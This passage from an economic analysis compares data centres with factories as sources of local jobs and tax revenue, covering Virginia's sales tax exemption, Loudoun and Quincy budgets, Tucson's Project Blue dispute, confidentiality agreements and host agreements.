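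Finding no effect on house prices near the site is compatible with finding a rise across the county. If every home in a county gains 3%, those near the data centre gain nothing relative to those a few miles away.

### Large factories under the same scrutiny

Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti published the best-known evidence for factories in 2010. They compared counties that won a large plant with the runners-up, much like Bahar and Wright's August comparison, and reported that within five years existing plants in the winning counties became 12% more productive than those in the losing counties. Productivity here means output from a given amount of labour and equipment, so the result is weak evidence about the number of jobs.

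Later studies have been less favourable. *Agglomeration Spillovers and Persistence* (Patrick and Partridge, 2022) used confidential census records and found little evidence that the average heavily subsidised plant makes its neighbours more productive. *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives* (Slattery and Zidar, 2020) found some direct job gains from attracting a company but no strong evidence of wider local growth. Doubts about whether data centres transform a local economy therefore apply to large factories too.

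Moretti's multiplier of about 1.6 extra local service jobs for each manufacturing job is an average for cities. A rural county with fewer shops and services would probably gain less. Bahar and Wright calculate a similar multiplier for data centres in the median hyperscale county, 2.27 other jobs for each data-centre job. They assume that the county's four data centres employ 125 people each, and divide the other 1,137 jobs in their estimate by the resulting 500.

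That calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. It uses a 4.5% rise in total employment, but the May paper's own estimate for hyperscale counties is 3.3%. At 3.3%, the total gain is about 1,200 jobs and the multiplier falls to 1.4. If each data centre also employs 200 people, the multiplier falls to 0.5. The MIT study found little growth in shops and restaurants, which also suggests that the true multiplier is low.

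Wu and Liu (2026) studied a more recent case, the chip plants in Maricopa County, Arizona, where TSMC and Intel have committed about $300 billion through the 2030s. Their Federal Reserve Bank of Boston paper, *Where the CHIPS Fall*, compares the county with a weighted mix of other counties from April 2021, when TSMC began building its first Maricopa plant, until the end of 2025.

The investment added an average of about 16,800 jobs over the period and 26,500 in the final year. The average included 9,700 jobs in construction and 7,100 in supply industries, mostly wholesale trade and technical services. Chip manufacturing had no measurable net gain in jobs. TSMC had hired more than 3,000 people by early 2025, but Intel was cutting jobs at the same time. Wu and Liu also note that chip plants need six times as much capital per worker as the manufacturing average.

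This pattern of many construction jobs and few measured gains in permanent production jobs resembles the usual criticism of data centres. But the lack of a net gain is specific to a county where another chip maker was shrinking, and 3,000 jobs at one site is still far more than any data centre described so far provides. The estimates also cover less than a quarter of the planned investment, so production jobs may grow as more plants open.

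The Maricopa results are also limited because they cover one county, where construction began during the recovery from the pandemic. Wu and Liu tested whether remote working or population growth could explain the gains and found little evidence that they did, but they can't rule out every other local change. House prices and consumer prices also rose by 4 to 5 percentage points more than in the comparison counties. Wu and Liu treat this difference as descriptive because the pandemic also affected prices.

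The Arizona figures are another reason to doubt Bahar and Wright's May estimate. Tens of billions of dollars of investment added 16,800 jobs in Maricopa County. Bahar and Wright put the cost of a hyperscale campus at $500 million to $2 billion, so one or two campuses would have to create several times as many jobs per dollar as the Maricopa investment did to add 4,400.

### Data centres and factories side by side

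None of these studies uses the same method to measure data centres and factories. The closest comparison is between separate estimates for chip plants and data centres. Erten and colleagues, cited by Wu and Liu, studied all the counties that the federal chip subsidies may have affected. On average, each county gained 110 to 180 jobs in the core chip industry and 140 to 200 in non-residential construction.

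Those numbers are close to the data-centre results of 100 to 200 jobs in data processing and telecommunications in the August study and 195 in non-residential building in Texas. But the chip figures are averages over counties with very different amounts of investment, so a chip plant and a data centre of equal cost might not create the same number of jobs. Still, data centres seem closer to chip plants than to car plants in the number of jobs they create.

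For a car plant, the conclusion depends much less on the method. If a plant hired 3,000 people, half of them from local employers who never replaced them, and created no jobs at suppliers or shops, the county would still gain 1,500 jobs, more than seven times the top of the August range for data centres. Critics therefore have good grounds to say that a large car plant creates far more jobs than a data centre, even if the multipliers quoted for factories are too high.

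A better study would compare counties that competed for both kinds of project, measuring jobs, wages and house prices in the same way for each over ten years. Few counties may have seriously competed for both, because a car plant needs a large workforce and good transport, while a data centre mostly needs power and fibre.

### What older data centres show about AI campuses

Most of these studies describe data centres from before the AI boom, and nobody can yet measure the long-term effect of an AI campus that opened in 2025. Alvarez and colleagues' May results end in 2020, and the MIT study's data end in 2023. Bahar and Wright's records run to 2024, but their estimates of effects six years after opening include only data centres that opened by 2018.

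Large data centres due to open in 2027 are a median of 34 miles from a major city centre, 26% further than those opening in 2026, according to Atlanta Agent Magazine's *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate?*. In 2026 the typical large data centre had 32 homes per square mile around it, compared with 116 in 2017, although only eight large ones opened that year. If Yue and Zeng are right about rural counties, more of the new host counties will see little gain in jobs or wages.

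Estimates of jobs per megawatt are especially risky to apply to new campuses. At the MIT estimate of 2.74 jobs per megawatt, the 482 MW data centre at Hawesville would add about 1,320 jobs. But it should have only 95 to 190 permanent staff, so each would have to support 6 to 13 other jobs. The estimate comes from years when data centres employed far more people per megawatt.

In their May paper, however, Bahar and Wright found a larger gain for data centres that opened from 2015 to 2019 (6.4%) than for earlier ones (2.9%), and they suggest that the centres' growing size explains this. The difference could be due to chance, and both figures share the paper's other problems. But a campus that takes five years or more to build, with thousands of workers on site, could easily affect construction jobs and rents more than the older data centres did, and a small county may notice this long before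 anyone can measure the permanent effect.

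## Local tax revenue and subsidies

A data centre adds few permanent jobs, so its value to a host community depends mostly on the tax it pays. A county that taxes the computers as well as the building may collect several times as much as one that taxes only the building, even if their data centres are identical.

### Which taxes, and who collects them

| Tax | What it falls on | Who mostly collects it in the United States |
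|---|---|---|
| Real property tax | Land and buildings | County, city and school district |
| Personal property tax | Computers, generators and other equipment | The same, where state law allows it |
| Sales tax | Purchases of equipment and building materials | State, with a smaller local share |
| Electricity tax | Power used or the utility's sales | State or city |

Oklahoma State University Extension's *The economics of data centers* (2026) gives the example of a $100 million building that holds $400 million of servers. A host community that exempts the servers from tax gives up four fifths of the taxable value. Some communities accept payments in lieu of taxes instead, which are predictable but often lower than the full tax.

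Computers also lose value quickly. Loudoun County, Virginia, taxes real property at $0.805 a year per $100 of value and data-centre equipment at $4.15, according to Blue Ridge Leader. If a county with those rates valued computers at 50% of their purchase price in the first year and 10 percentage points less each year after that, tax on the computers in the example would fall from $8.3 million in the first year to $1.7 million in the fifth, averaging $5 million a year. Tax on the building would be about $0.8 million a year.

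Revenue jumps again when the operator replaces the computers. If the operator waits seven years instead of five, and the county keeps valuing the old machines at 10% of their purchase price, average revenue falls to $4 million. This cycle has little effect on total revenue in a county with dozens of data centres, because operators replace their computers in different years. But in a county with only one campus, revenue from computers could fall by 80% before it recovers, so it would be unwise to hire teachers based on the first year's payment.

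Many states give less school aid to districts with more taxable property, which can offset part of the gain from a data centre. Suppose a data centre adds $500 million to a district's tax base, and the state expects the district to raise $5 per $1,000 of taxable property. State aid then falls by $2.5 million. If the district's own school tax is $8 per $1,000, it collects $4 million and keeps $1.5 million. If the host community has abated 85% of the tax but the formula still counts the full value, the district collects $0.6 million and ends up $1.9 million worse off. Virginia's formula counts real property, residents' incomes and retail sales but excludes business equipment, so Virginia counties keep most of the tax they collect on computers.

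### Few workers, few pupils

The best argument for data centres is that the host needs to spend little of this tax on serving them. Schools are usually the largest local expense, and a site with few workers brings few children. It also needs little policing and adds little traffic once construction ends.

The hypothetical campus described earlier has 200 workers and pays $20 million a year in local tax, while the factory has 1,000 workers and pays $5 million. Suppose half of each workforce moves in from elsewhere, and each new household costs the county $10,000 a year more in services than it pays in tax. The campus's new households would then cost the county $1 million a year, leaving a surplus of $19 million, while the factory's would cost $5 million, as much as the factory pays in tax.

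How much a factory adds to the cost of local services depends on how many of its workers move in from elsewhere. If it hires only people who already live in the county, it adds almost nothing, and it may reduce what the county spends on people without work. New families add more to costs in a growing suburb with crowded schools than in a shrinking rural county that has empty classrooms and would welcome them.

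Unleash Prosperity, an American group that campaigns for lower taxes, claims that data centres in Loudoun pay more than $26 in tax for every dollar of government services they receive. Loudoun expects nearly $1.3 billion in tax from data-centre equipment in the fiscal year ending June 2027, according to The Commonwealth Institute's *Virginia's Data Center Tax Debate* (2026). At 26 to 1, the services would cost about $50 million. That ratio may be too high, but even if the services cost five times as much, the county would keep more than $1 billion. Data centres therefore benefit the county's budget, as their defenders say, though this calculation leaves out costs that fall elsewhere, such as higher electricity bills across the region.

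### Loudoun County

Loudoun has used some of the money to cut taxes. At the 2016 real property tax rate of $1.145 per $100 of assessed value, the owner of a $700,000 house would pay about $2,400 a year more than now. Actual bills have not fallen by that much because house values have risen. In 2026 the rate stayed the same but the average homeowner's bill rose by about $141, though a cut in the vehicle tax offset some of this.

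Loudoun Coalition, a local group, calculates in *FY 2027 Budget* (2026) that spending by county departments also grew, by an average of 10% a year between fiscal 2023 and 2027, up from 8% in the previous five years. Data centres provide 45% of local tax revenue in the new budget and 69% of the increase in that revenue. JLARC had put their share of local tax revenue at 31% in fiscal 2023.

Dependence on one industry is risky because most of the revenue comes from recent purchases. On the depreciation schedule above, a county whose computers are spread evenly over five ages would lose about 27% of its equipment revenue if companies bought nothing for one year, even if none of them left or closed a building. For Loudoun, that would be about $350 million.

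Loudoun County set up a Revenue Stabilization Fund in 2023 to guard against this risk, and its proposed budget for fiscal 2026 added $47.7 million to complete the fund, according to Mary Scott Nabers' *Loudoun County proposes $4.7B budget for schools, infrastructure* (2025). The county is also using more data-centre revenue to pay for roads and buildings that it would otherwise have financed with debt. This is safer than spending the revenue on salaries, because the county can postpone a new road if revenue falls.

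Neighbouring Prince William County has raised its tax on computer equipment from $4.15 to $4.50 per $100 and lowered its real property rate, according to Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*. A host community can therefore raise its taxes on data centres after they open, unless it has agreed not to. Very high rates could lead companies to install their next computers elsewhere.

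### Quincy, Washington

Quincy is a farming town of about 8,500 people with roughly 30 data centres. They make up 57% of its property tax base, which was worth more than $6.1 billion in 2025, according to the Columbia Basin Herald (2026). That is about $400,000 of data-centre property per resident. MRSC, which advises local governments in Washington, repeats a report that data centres pay about 75% of the town's property tax, but 57% fits the known payments better, because data centres pay $25 million of a $44 million school levy, which is also 57%.

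The town has gained a high school, a library, a fire station and pavements along most of its roads. Better Cities Project's *Data Centers Can Fund a City's Future* reports that the town's poverty rate fell from 29.4% in 2012 to 6.2% in 2024. Estimates for such a small town are imprecise, and data centres don't explain the whole change, but the new public buildings are good evidence that the revenue is real.

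A school levy in Washington raises a fixed sum, which the district divides among property owners in proportion to the value of their property. If some property loses value, the schools still receive the full sum, but other owners pay more of it. If Quincy's data centres lost half their value, other owners' share of the $44 million levy would rise by almost 40%, from $19 million to about $26.5 million.

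La Corte and Lieb of the Associated Press reported in *Revenue soars in Washington town that became data center hub* that Quincy gave its first data centres no property tax breaks. The state later waived sales tax on the equipment. Because Quincy and Loudoun both tax the computers, their revenue is no guide to what a county would earn if it had agreed to exempt them.

### Rural hosts with abatements

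Morrow County, in rural Oregon, used temporary property tax exemptions to attract five data centres. City Journal reports that three are still exempt and that the other two already pay about a third of the county's property tax. If each exempt centre is as valuable as each taxed one, taxing all five would raise the industry's share to more than half. The county has gained a great deal despite the exemptions, and it will gain more if they expire on time and the owners keep replacing their computers.

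The length of an exemption matters more for a data centre than for most factories. If the computers are replaced every five years, a 15-year exemption covers three sets and a 20-year exemption covers four. Boring's *Fifty-Seven Jobs* describes a campus in Abilene, Texas, that received an 85% property tax discount for 20 years and employs 57 people. With that discount, the $500 million site in the earlier example would pay about $0.9 million a year instead of $5.8 million.

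A small tax payment may still be more than the county collected when the land was a farm, and the county would have few new pupils to teach. But it would leave little to cover damaged roads, extra fire protection or a loss of state school aid. The surplus that defenders of data centres describe depends on the tax bill staying large.

Construction can bring in tax revenue even where a community has given up much of the later property tax. In Richland Parish, Louisiana, the site of Meta's Hyperion data centre, higher sales tax receipts helped pay for teacher bonuses of up to $50,000, according to Oklahoma State University Extension. One-off bonuses are a sensible use of this revenue because most of it will stop when construction ends.

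In rural Mecklenburg County, Virginia, Microsoft's data centres supply about a quarter of the county's budget, and the revenue helped to pay for a new high school and a cut in the property tax rate, according to Cardinal News (2026). The state bore most of the cost of the main incentive, a sales tax exemption, because it would have received most of the tax.

### What Virginia gives up

Virginia created its tax exemption for data centres in 2008 to help Mecklenburg County, and officials expected it to cost the state up to $1.54 million a year. Two years later, after Apple chose North Carolina for a large data centre, legislators extended the exemption statewide. By fiscal 2025, its yearly cost was roughly a thousand times the original estimate.

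There are two official figures for that year. The Virginia Department of Taxation reports $1.94 billion, which includes state, regional and local sales tax on $33.2 billion of purchases. The Commonwealth of Virginia's annual financial report gives $1.6 billion without specifying which of these taxes it covers. The difference is almost certainly the 1% local sales tax, which comes to $332 million on those purchases. Subtracting that leaves $1.61 billion. So $1.9 billion is the right figure for what all Virginia's governments gave up, and $1.6 billion is closer to the cost to the state.

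JLARC's *Economic Development Incentives 2025* (2025) leaves out regional taxes as well. This helps explain why it puts the cost in fiscal 2024 at $1.02 billion, while the tax department's total was $1.29 billion.

Counties collect most of the revenue that data centres generate, while the state bears most of the cost of attracting them. The table uses the tax department's estimates for purchases in fiscal 2024 and 2025 and shows the 1% local tax separately. Regional taxes make the split between state and local amounts slightly imprecise.

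| | Sales tax given up | Tax expected over five years |
|---|---|---|
| State and regional | $2.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Local | $0.5 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Total | $3.2 billion | $5.3 billion |

Local governments collect more than six dollars for each dollar of tax they give up, while the state gets back about 64 cents. JLARC's estimate of the state's return is lower, at about 48 cents per dollar exempted, which is still slightly more than the 41 cents from the average Virginia incentive, according to *Primary documents*, a compilation of official findings. By this measure, the exemption pays for itself for Virginia's governments as a whole but not for the state alone. However, the measure treats all the exempted tax as lost revenue, including tax on projects that would not have come without the exemption.

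Loudoun and Prince William collect much of the local revenue from data centres, but sales tax helps to fund schools throughout Virginia, so a county with no data centres loses school funding and gets no property tax in return. Perez reports in *Virginia schools losing millions from data center tax breaks* that Good Jobs First, a group that campaigns against wasteful business subsidies, estimates that the sales tax exemption cost the state's schools more than $250 million in a year.

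State exemptions can also cost local governments money directly. In Georgia, they are projected to cost localities $1.1 billion in 2026, according to AutoInformed's summary of a later Good Jobs First report. A county that hosts a data centre can lose sales tax because of the state's decision, while a county without one may lose little.

### Would the data centres have come anyway?

The tax department reports $1.70 of revenue for every dollar exempted, counting all the revenue as a result of the exemption. It also calculates what would happen without the exemption, assuming from JLARC's 2019 work that 90% of the investment would have gone elsewhere.

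The result depends on that assumption. If every project had come without the exemption, Virginia's governments would have collected the $5.3 billion in the table plus the $3.2 billion they gave up, which is about $8.6 billion when added before rounding. With the exemption, they collect about 62% of that total. The exemption therefore pays for itself only if fewer than about 62% of the projects would have come anyway. For the state and regional share alone, the break-even point is about 39%.

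JLARC's estimate of 10% is well below both break-even points, and Justice and Shepherd's estimate of 70% for Georgia is above both. According to AIER's *Plan of Record*, a research draft, the Upjohn Institute economist Timothy Bartik finds that business incentives typically determine between 2 and 25% of location choices, which would mean that at least 75% of projects would have come anyway. Bartik's range covers many industries, and an exemption from a 6% sales tax on billions of dollars of computers is a larger inducement than most. But Virginia now has a huge cluster of data centres that companies want to be near, so 10% is probably too low for new projects there.

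What a community gets for its subsidies may also depend on who owns the data centre. State incentives equal about 2% of construction investment in counties with hyperscale centres and 62% in counties with colocation centres, according to Brookings' August summary of research by Bahar and Wright. They conclude that hyperscale companies choose sites for their power, land and fibre, and that the centres with the smallest job gains receive the largest subsidies relative to investment.

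The 2% figure is plausible, but the 62% figure is weak evidence that taxpayers fund most of a typical colocation centre. A 6% sales tax exemption can equal 62% of an investment only if the exempt purchases are about ten times as large as the investment. This could happen if the calculation compares years of computer purchases by tenants with the landlord's spending on the building. By comparison, Virginia's exemption was worth 4% of all the investment that its operators reported in fiscal 2025. The general point that incentives are badly aimed may still be right.

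### Subsidy per job

Critics often divide the subsidy by the number of jobs. *Plan of Record* attributes to Good Jobs First a figure of about $1.4 million per job for 339 data-centre jobs in Illinois. In fiscal 2025, Virginia's exemption came to about $207,000 for each of the 9,395 jobs that operators reported. Virginia's cost recurs each year because the exemption also covers replacement computers, whereas a factory usually gets most of its support once.

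Factory deals vary widely too. City Journal reports that Alabama promised about $260 million in tax abatements for an aluminium plant that should employ about 1,000 people, or $260,000 per job. Louisiana promised almost $2.6 billion for the Hyundai steel mill, which comes with about 1,300 jobs. That is about $2 million per job, more than for the Illinois data centres. *Municipalities weigh economic benefits* (Axios, 2025) reports that Google's data centre in Council Bluffs, Iowa, employs 900 people and received just over $36 million in incentives. That is about $40,000 per job, although the total may leave out the state's sales tax exemption.

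Bartik's usual benchmark is about $200,000 for each job that an incentive actually creates, a stricter test than counting every job at a site. If incentives changed only one location decision in eight, near the middle of Bartik's range, the Illinois figure would rise from $1.4 million to about $11 million per job created. The cost per job of the factory deals would rise by the same factor. TIME quotes Bartik as saying that data centres may bring some fiscal benefits but that the industry is "vastly overstating them".

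Subsidy per job is a poor measure for a county that wants a data centre for its taxes. Suppose a county abates $30 million in tax over ten years for a site that employs 50 people and still pays $40 million in other local tax. The county is $40 million better off if the abatement attracted the site, but has lost $30 million if the site would have come anyway. The subsidy is $600,000 per job in both cases.

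A more useful test weights the two outcomes by their probability. In this example, the county gains on average only if the abatement has at least a 43% chance of determining where the project is built. At 25%, the top of Bartik's range, the county would expect to lose $12.5 million. A fuller estimate would also subtract the cost of services and consider other possible uses of the site.

Judging a data centre subsidy by jobs is fairer for a state than for a local government. The tax department says most state revenue from data centres comes from workers' income and spending, while local revenue comes mainly from property. A state that gives up sales tax for a site with few workers therefore has few ways to recover the money. Virginia also makes jobs a condition of the exemption, normally at least 50 for each data centre, so it is reasonable to judge the policy partly by the jobs it brings.

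Peter Orazem, an economist at Iowa State University, told Axios that leaders who mainly want jobs have better industries to compete for, but that a data centre may be worth it for the future property tax. This seems right, as long as the incentive doesn't waive most of that tax.

### States that have cut incentives

Forty states subsidise data centres in some way, and at least 14 of them do not disclose the cost, according to CBPP's *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026). CBPP, a research group that generally favours higher public spending, counts at least 25 states where legislators proposed to repeal or restrict the subsidies in 2026. Eight states passed such laws, but only Maine repealed all of its subsidies. Alabama shortened the period for which companies can claim its subsidies, and Oregon paused its subsidies pending a study. The governors of Illinois,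 Massachusetts and Ohio also paused programmes, although a governor can reverse a pause more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

These changes weaken the usual argument for incentives, that a state without them will lose projects to its neighbours. If several states withdraw their incentives together, each risks losing fewer projects. But states that keep their exemptions could attract more projects, so the pressure to compete remains.

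### Virginia's electricity tax

Virginia's Senate proposed ending the sales tax exemption for data centres in 2027, but the House of Delegates wanted to keep it and require cleaner energy. After months of dispute, they kept the exemption and added a tax of 1.1 cents on each kWh that data centres use. *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026) describes the new tax as the first of its kind. The tax runs from July 2026 to June 2028, and the state will refund anything it collects above $600 million a year.

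A 300 MW campus that uses 90% of its capacity would owe about $26 million a year in tax before any refund. Unlike a property tax on computers, this tax does not shrink as they age. But the money goes to the state, so the host county gets no direct share.

The tax would reach its $600 million limit at an average data centre demand of about 6,200 MW, compared with roughly 5,050 MW in 2023. Growth beyond that level would bring in no more money, so the effective rate would fall. Even at the limit, the tax would recover less than a third of the $1.94 billion that the exemption cost in fiscal 2025.

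The Data Center Coalition says the tax will raise costs for Virginians and drive away investment, Virginia Business reports. The tax may discourage some projects, but companies that pay it still keep a much larger exemption. That exemption runs until 2035, or until 2040 or 2050 for operators that meet higher investment and job targets, currently only Amazon. A legislative committee must recommend by 15 December 2026 whether to extend the exemption, change it or let it expire.

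## How towns decide, and what they can ask for

A large data centre needs land, zoning, water and a power contract, and a different public body may control each. Project Blue, a campus near Tucson, Arizona, needed decisions from a county, a city and two state agencies. Although the city refused, the campus is now under construction.

### Project Blue

Local officials discussed the project for at least two years before the public heard of it, according to the news site AZ Luminaria (2025). Pima County and City of Tucson officials had signed non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) that barred them from revealing the company's plans. Tucson's mayor met the project's leaders in 2023 without knowing that they wanted to build a data centre. Matt Heinz, an elected county supervisor, later learned that an NDA he had never heard of applied to him.

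In June 2025 the supervisors voted 3–2 to rezone 290 acres of county land and sell it for nearly $21 million, the Arizona Daily Star reported. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, had required the county to keep the campus's electricity use secret and to disclose little about its water use (*KGUN 9's City of Tucson shares details on Project Blue potential water and energy*).

The sale depended on Tucson annexing the land, which would let the city supply water. *Project Blue*, an information page the City of Tucson published in July, includes a consultant's forecast that the first phase would create 180 permanent jobs paying an average of $64,000. It would also generate $250 million in tax over ten years, with $97 million going to the city, $60 million to the county and $93 million to the state. At full size, two campuses would use about 1,910 acre-feet (620 million gallons) of recycled water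 a year, or 6% of the city's recycled water supply.

On 6 August the city council unanimously refused. The Arizona Daily Star attributed the vote partly to secrecy. A day earlier, council member Nikki Lee had warned that the developers would go to a "plan B" if the city said no, AZ Luminaria reported.

Beale then waived the annexation condition, switched to air cooling and continued under the county's jurisdiction. Amazon, the intended operator, withdrew after the cooling changed (Axios, *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County*, 2025). In December the state's utility regulator approved the power contract after a nine-hour meeting at which most speakers objected (AZ Luminaria). Beale hopes to complete the first phase by the end of 2028, a year or more later than first planned (Kunichoff, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*,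 2026). The company that owns the site's wells may pump 96 acre-feet of groundwater a year.

The refusal changed the project. The permitted pumping is about a twentieth of what the city had expected to supply, although the earlier figure covered two campuses and the water would have been recycled. But Tucson has probably lost most of its $97 million, and its residents still share a grid with the data centre.

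### Who controls which cost

| Decision | Who made it for Project Blue | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and land sale | Pima County | Location, land price |
| Annexation | City of Tucson | City water, city tax |
| Groundwater permits | State of Arizona | Pumping from wells |
| Power contract | Arizona Corporation Commission | Minimum bills, payment for new lines |

The city council had no say over the power contract. The Arizona Corporation Commission (2025) said its vote did not depend on the type of project, because Tucson Electric Power must serve every customer in its territory. One commissioner argued that rejecting the contract would have left the data centre on the utility's ordinary large-customer rates, without the contract's extra protections for other customers.

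Those protections include minimum monthly bills, termination fees and full payment for lines that serve only the campus. The contract lasts ten years, compared with 14 under Virginia's new rules. Rachel Walden, the only commissioner who voted no, supports the industry but wanted longer contracts and tougher penalties for leaving early.

Wisconsin divides the decisions in a similar way. Vantage Data Centers is building a $15 billion campus in Port Washington, a city north of Milwaukee. According to the city, the state regulator and the utility's parent company created a special rate for the project. The state also issues the permits for wetlands, stormwater and air emissions (Wisconsin DNR's *Port Washington Data Center Proposal*). The utility introduced the city to the company that first assembled the site, WPR reports. American utilities generally earn a return on what they build, so they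 gain from a large new customer.

A town that can't set the terms of a data centre's power contract can still ask to see the contract before it votes on zoning. In Tucson, the county voted almost six months before the regulator did.

### Confidentiality agreements

Tucson's defence of NDAs applies equally to factories. A company choosing a site may not want to alert competitors or worry its staff about a move that might never happen, and it may skip a town that refuses to sign an NDA. These agreements are common. In Wisconsin, officials signed them for four of seven large data-centre projects, according to WPR.

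NDAs prevent officials and residents from checking the proposal. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, told AZ Luminaria that elected officials need to know which company is coming so that they can examine its conduct elsewhere. Heinz proposed allowing NDAs in early talks and ending them before any government vote, which seems a reasonable compromise. Residents could also learn the peak demand for water and power without learning the company's name, and those figures matter more to most of them than the name does.

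Pima County put time limits on new NDAs in September 2025, but its lawyers reportedly concluded that it could not change existing ones. A year later, *Another secret data center* (Ferguson, 2026) found that an older agreement still covered a data centre proposed near the town of Sahuarita.

Secrecy can also continue after approval. In December 2026 a judge ruled that Port Washington had failed to respond properly to a neighbour's request for records about its data centre, and awarded the neighbour damages (Gaul, 2026, *Port Washington neighbors say data center records ruling against city validates their concerns*).

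### Refuse or pause

The most ambitious proposal for a pause is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026)). The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop work on any data centre that develops or runs AI models at scale, and on others above 20 MW that have very dense racks or liquid cooling. Work could resume only after Congress had passed laws that, among other things, prevented new data centres from raising consumers' electricity bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies. The laws would also have to require new data centres to create union jobs and give affected communities the power to reject them.

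Much of the bill is unrelated to host communities, including its requirements for federal approval of AI products before release and for policies to prevent AI from displacing workers. Sanders argues that Congress is far behind in understanding the technology and should not leave decisions about it to a few technology billionaires (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

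A national pause has one clear advantage for host communities over a local refusal, because the developer can't simply move to the next county. Jen Allen, a Pima County supervisor, made a related point about precedent, telling the Arizona Daily Star that the June land sale had "opened up the floodgates". Proposals followed in Marana, Sahuarita and Cochise County, though developers might have gone there anyway.

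Much of the bill's cost would fall on communities that already host data centres, because it would also stop companies from upgrading existing sites. If "upgrading" includes replacing old computers, Loudoun County could lose about $350 million in the first year, based on the earlier estimate for a year without purchases. The bill is unlikely to pass either chamber, according to PBS News' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*.

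Opponents use the factory comparison mostly to talk about jobs. Andrés Cano, another Pima County supervisor, said the region needs more well-paid jobs but that Project Blue is not the way to get them. Project Blue's pay is slightly above the average at Hyundai's car plant in Georgia, but the project brings far fewer jobs for the money, with 50 for each $1 billion invested compared with Hyundai's 590. The comparison weakens the electricity argument for the moratorium, which would stop a 25 MW AI centre but not an 800 MW smelter. The moratorium's sponsors can reply that a smelter does not raise their concerns about AI, but that argument is not about local costs.

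A single town that refuses may also end up in court. In September 2025, the board of Saline Township, a Michigan community of 2,277 people, rejected a rezoning for a large data centre. The landowners and the developer, Related Digital, sued, alleging that the township was unlawfully excluding a type of land use (Planet Detroit, 2025). Within weeks, the board voted 4–1 to settle. Its attorney said "this was not a choice between do we want it or not" (WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center* (2025)). The board feared what a court might allow on the land if the township lost.

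### Welcome it

Ted Neitzke, the mayor of Port Washington, supported accepting a data centre, arguing that the departure of manufacturers such as Simplicity, which made lawnmowers, had left the city dependent on property tax from homeowners. He claimed the data centre would almost double the value of the city's taxable property and could halve residents' property taxes (WPR, *Large data center may be coming to Port Washington*).

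Neitzke's argument doesn't depend on the data centre creating many jobs. He treats it as a source of tax to replace what factories used to pay, and tax is where data centres usually compare best with factories. But homeowners also pay tax to the county and schools, and the effect on their whole bill depends on how the city finances the project's roads and pipes.

The Arizona Manufacturers Council testified in favour of the Project Blue data centre's power contract, arguing that it made a large industrial user pay its fair share, according to Chamber Business News' *Corporation Commission approves TEP data center agreement*. This is some evidence that the council's members did not expect the data centre to take power they needed, although the council testified alongside the state chamber of commerce, which favours investment in general.

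### Accept on terms

Heinz supported Project Blue but wanted Beale's promises on cooling, renewable energy and training in a binding agreement before the land sale closed. Lee gave the reason for bargaining when she wrote that Tucson was deciding whether it wanted "to be part of how it is done" (AZ Luminaria). If the project will go ahead regardless, a host that refuses to negotiate gives up money and control and gets nothing in return.

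Small towns negotiate badly against large companies. Participants in a symposium that Brookings summarised said that the talks are often unequal and that towns have no good benchmark for judging whether an offer is generous.

A county short of water can use a typical factory as that benchmark. It can work out what the factory pays in tax for each gallon of peak water capacity and ask the data centre for at least as much, even if no factory wants the site.

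### Is there a factory to choose?

Defenders of data centres often argue that refusing one does not bring a factory, and the contested sites mostly support this. In Saline Township the alternative was farmland, as it is in Marana, where Beale says its air-cooled campus would use about 40 acre-feet of water a year on land where farming now uses 2,000. Tucson's site was in a county business park that allows light industry, but none of the officials who opposed the sale named another buyer.

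Manufacturers showed interest in two Wisconsin sites and then dropped out, as one did at the Jay mill. A chip maker considered the Port Washington land before the data centre's developer did. Microsoft is building in Mount Pleasant on land once meant for Foxconn.

The objection therefore holds against anyone who promises that a factory will come. It is much weaker against a host that asks for better terms, because a town can overcharge or undercharge for its water and land whether or not it has a second bidder. It also applies to one site at a time, while a power shortage can deter factories across the county.

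### Bargaining power before and after approval

Until the host approves a data centre, the developer can't build it and the host can't collect tax from it. How much the host can demand depends on how many other sites would suit the developer. Beale could manage without Tucson's water because air cooling was available. A developer who needs a particular substation has fewer alternatives, and each town that bans data centres reduces the number of available sites further.

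In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon argued that hosts can gain bargaining power after a company invests, which he called the obsolescing bargain. In his example, a government offers a foreign mining company generous terms because the company could still invest elsewhere. Once the company has paid for shafts and railways that it can't take away, the government can raise its taxes, and the company will usually pay them and stay.

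Data centres fit this pattern in part. If the $14 billion of non-computer assets at a 1,000 MW campus would last 20 years, an owner who left at the start would lose about $700 million a year, ignoring interest and resale. The owner would therefore accept a large tax increase before leaving. Prince William County's recent tax increase on computer equipment was tiny by comparison. It costs an owner $420,000 a year on $400 million of computers, which the county values at 30% of their price.

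But Vernon was writing about national governments, which can rewrite their own laws. A town has to keep its contracts and obey the state. In its *Development Agreement* (2025) with Vantage, the City of Port Washington recognises the company's right to build under the May 2025 zoning rules as "vested", which makes it hard for a later council to tighten them. The city also can't change the Wisconsin law that exempts some of the equipment from property tax.

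In Saline Township, money already spent helped the developers. By the time a resident's challenge reached court, they had paid the utility a non-refundable $40 million and ordered $2 billion of equipment. A lawyer on their side cited such commitments as a reason not to delay the project, according to Planet Detroit. In Vernon's account, a government would have used the same spending as leverage over the developers.

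The owner can also put its next computers elsewhere. Vernon's idea therefore applies better to a state, or a county free to change its general tax rates, than to a small town that signs a long agreement and so has to get what it wants beforehand.

### What host agreements contain

A host agreement is a contract in which a developer promises a community payments, limits or services. The table gives some of the main terms in three recent cases.

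| Host | Payments | Limits | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saline Township | $14 million for fire services, farmland and a community fund | No evaporative cooling, no expansion, about 200 acres kept open | Court judgment |
| Pima County | $5 million at first, $10 million in later phases | Air cooling | Contract |
| Port Washington | Roads and pipes, which the city repays from new tax | City may buy unused northern land from 2039 | Contract |

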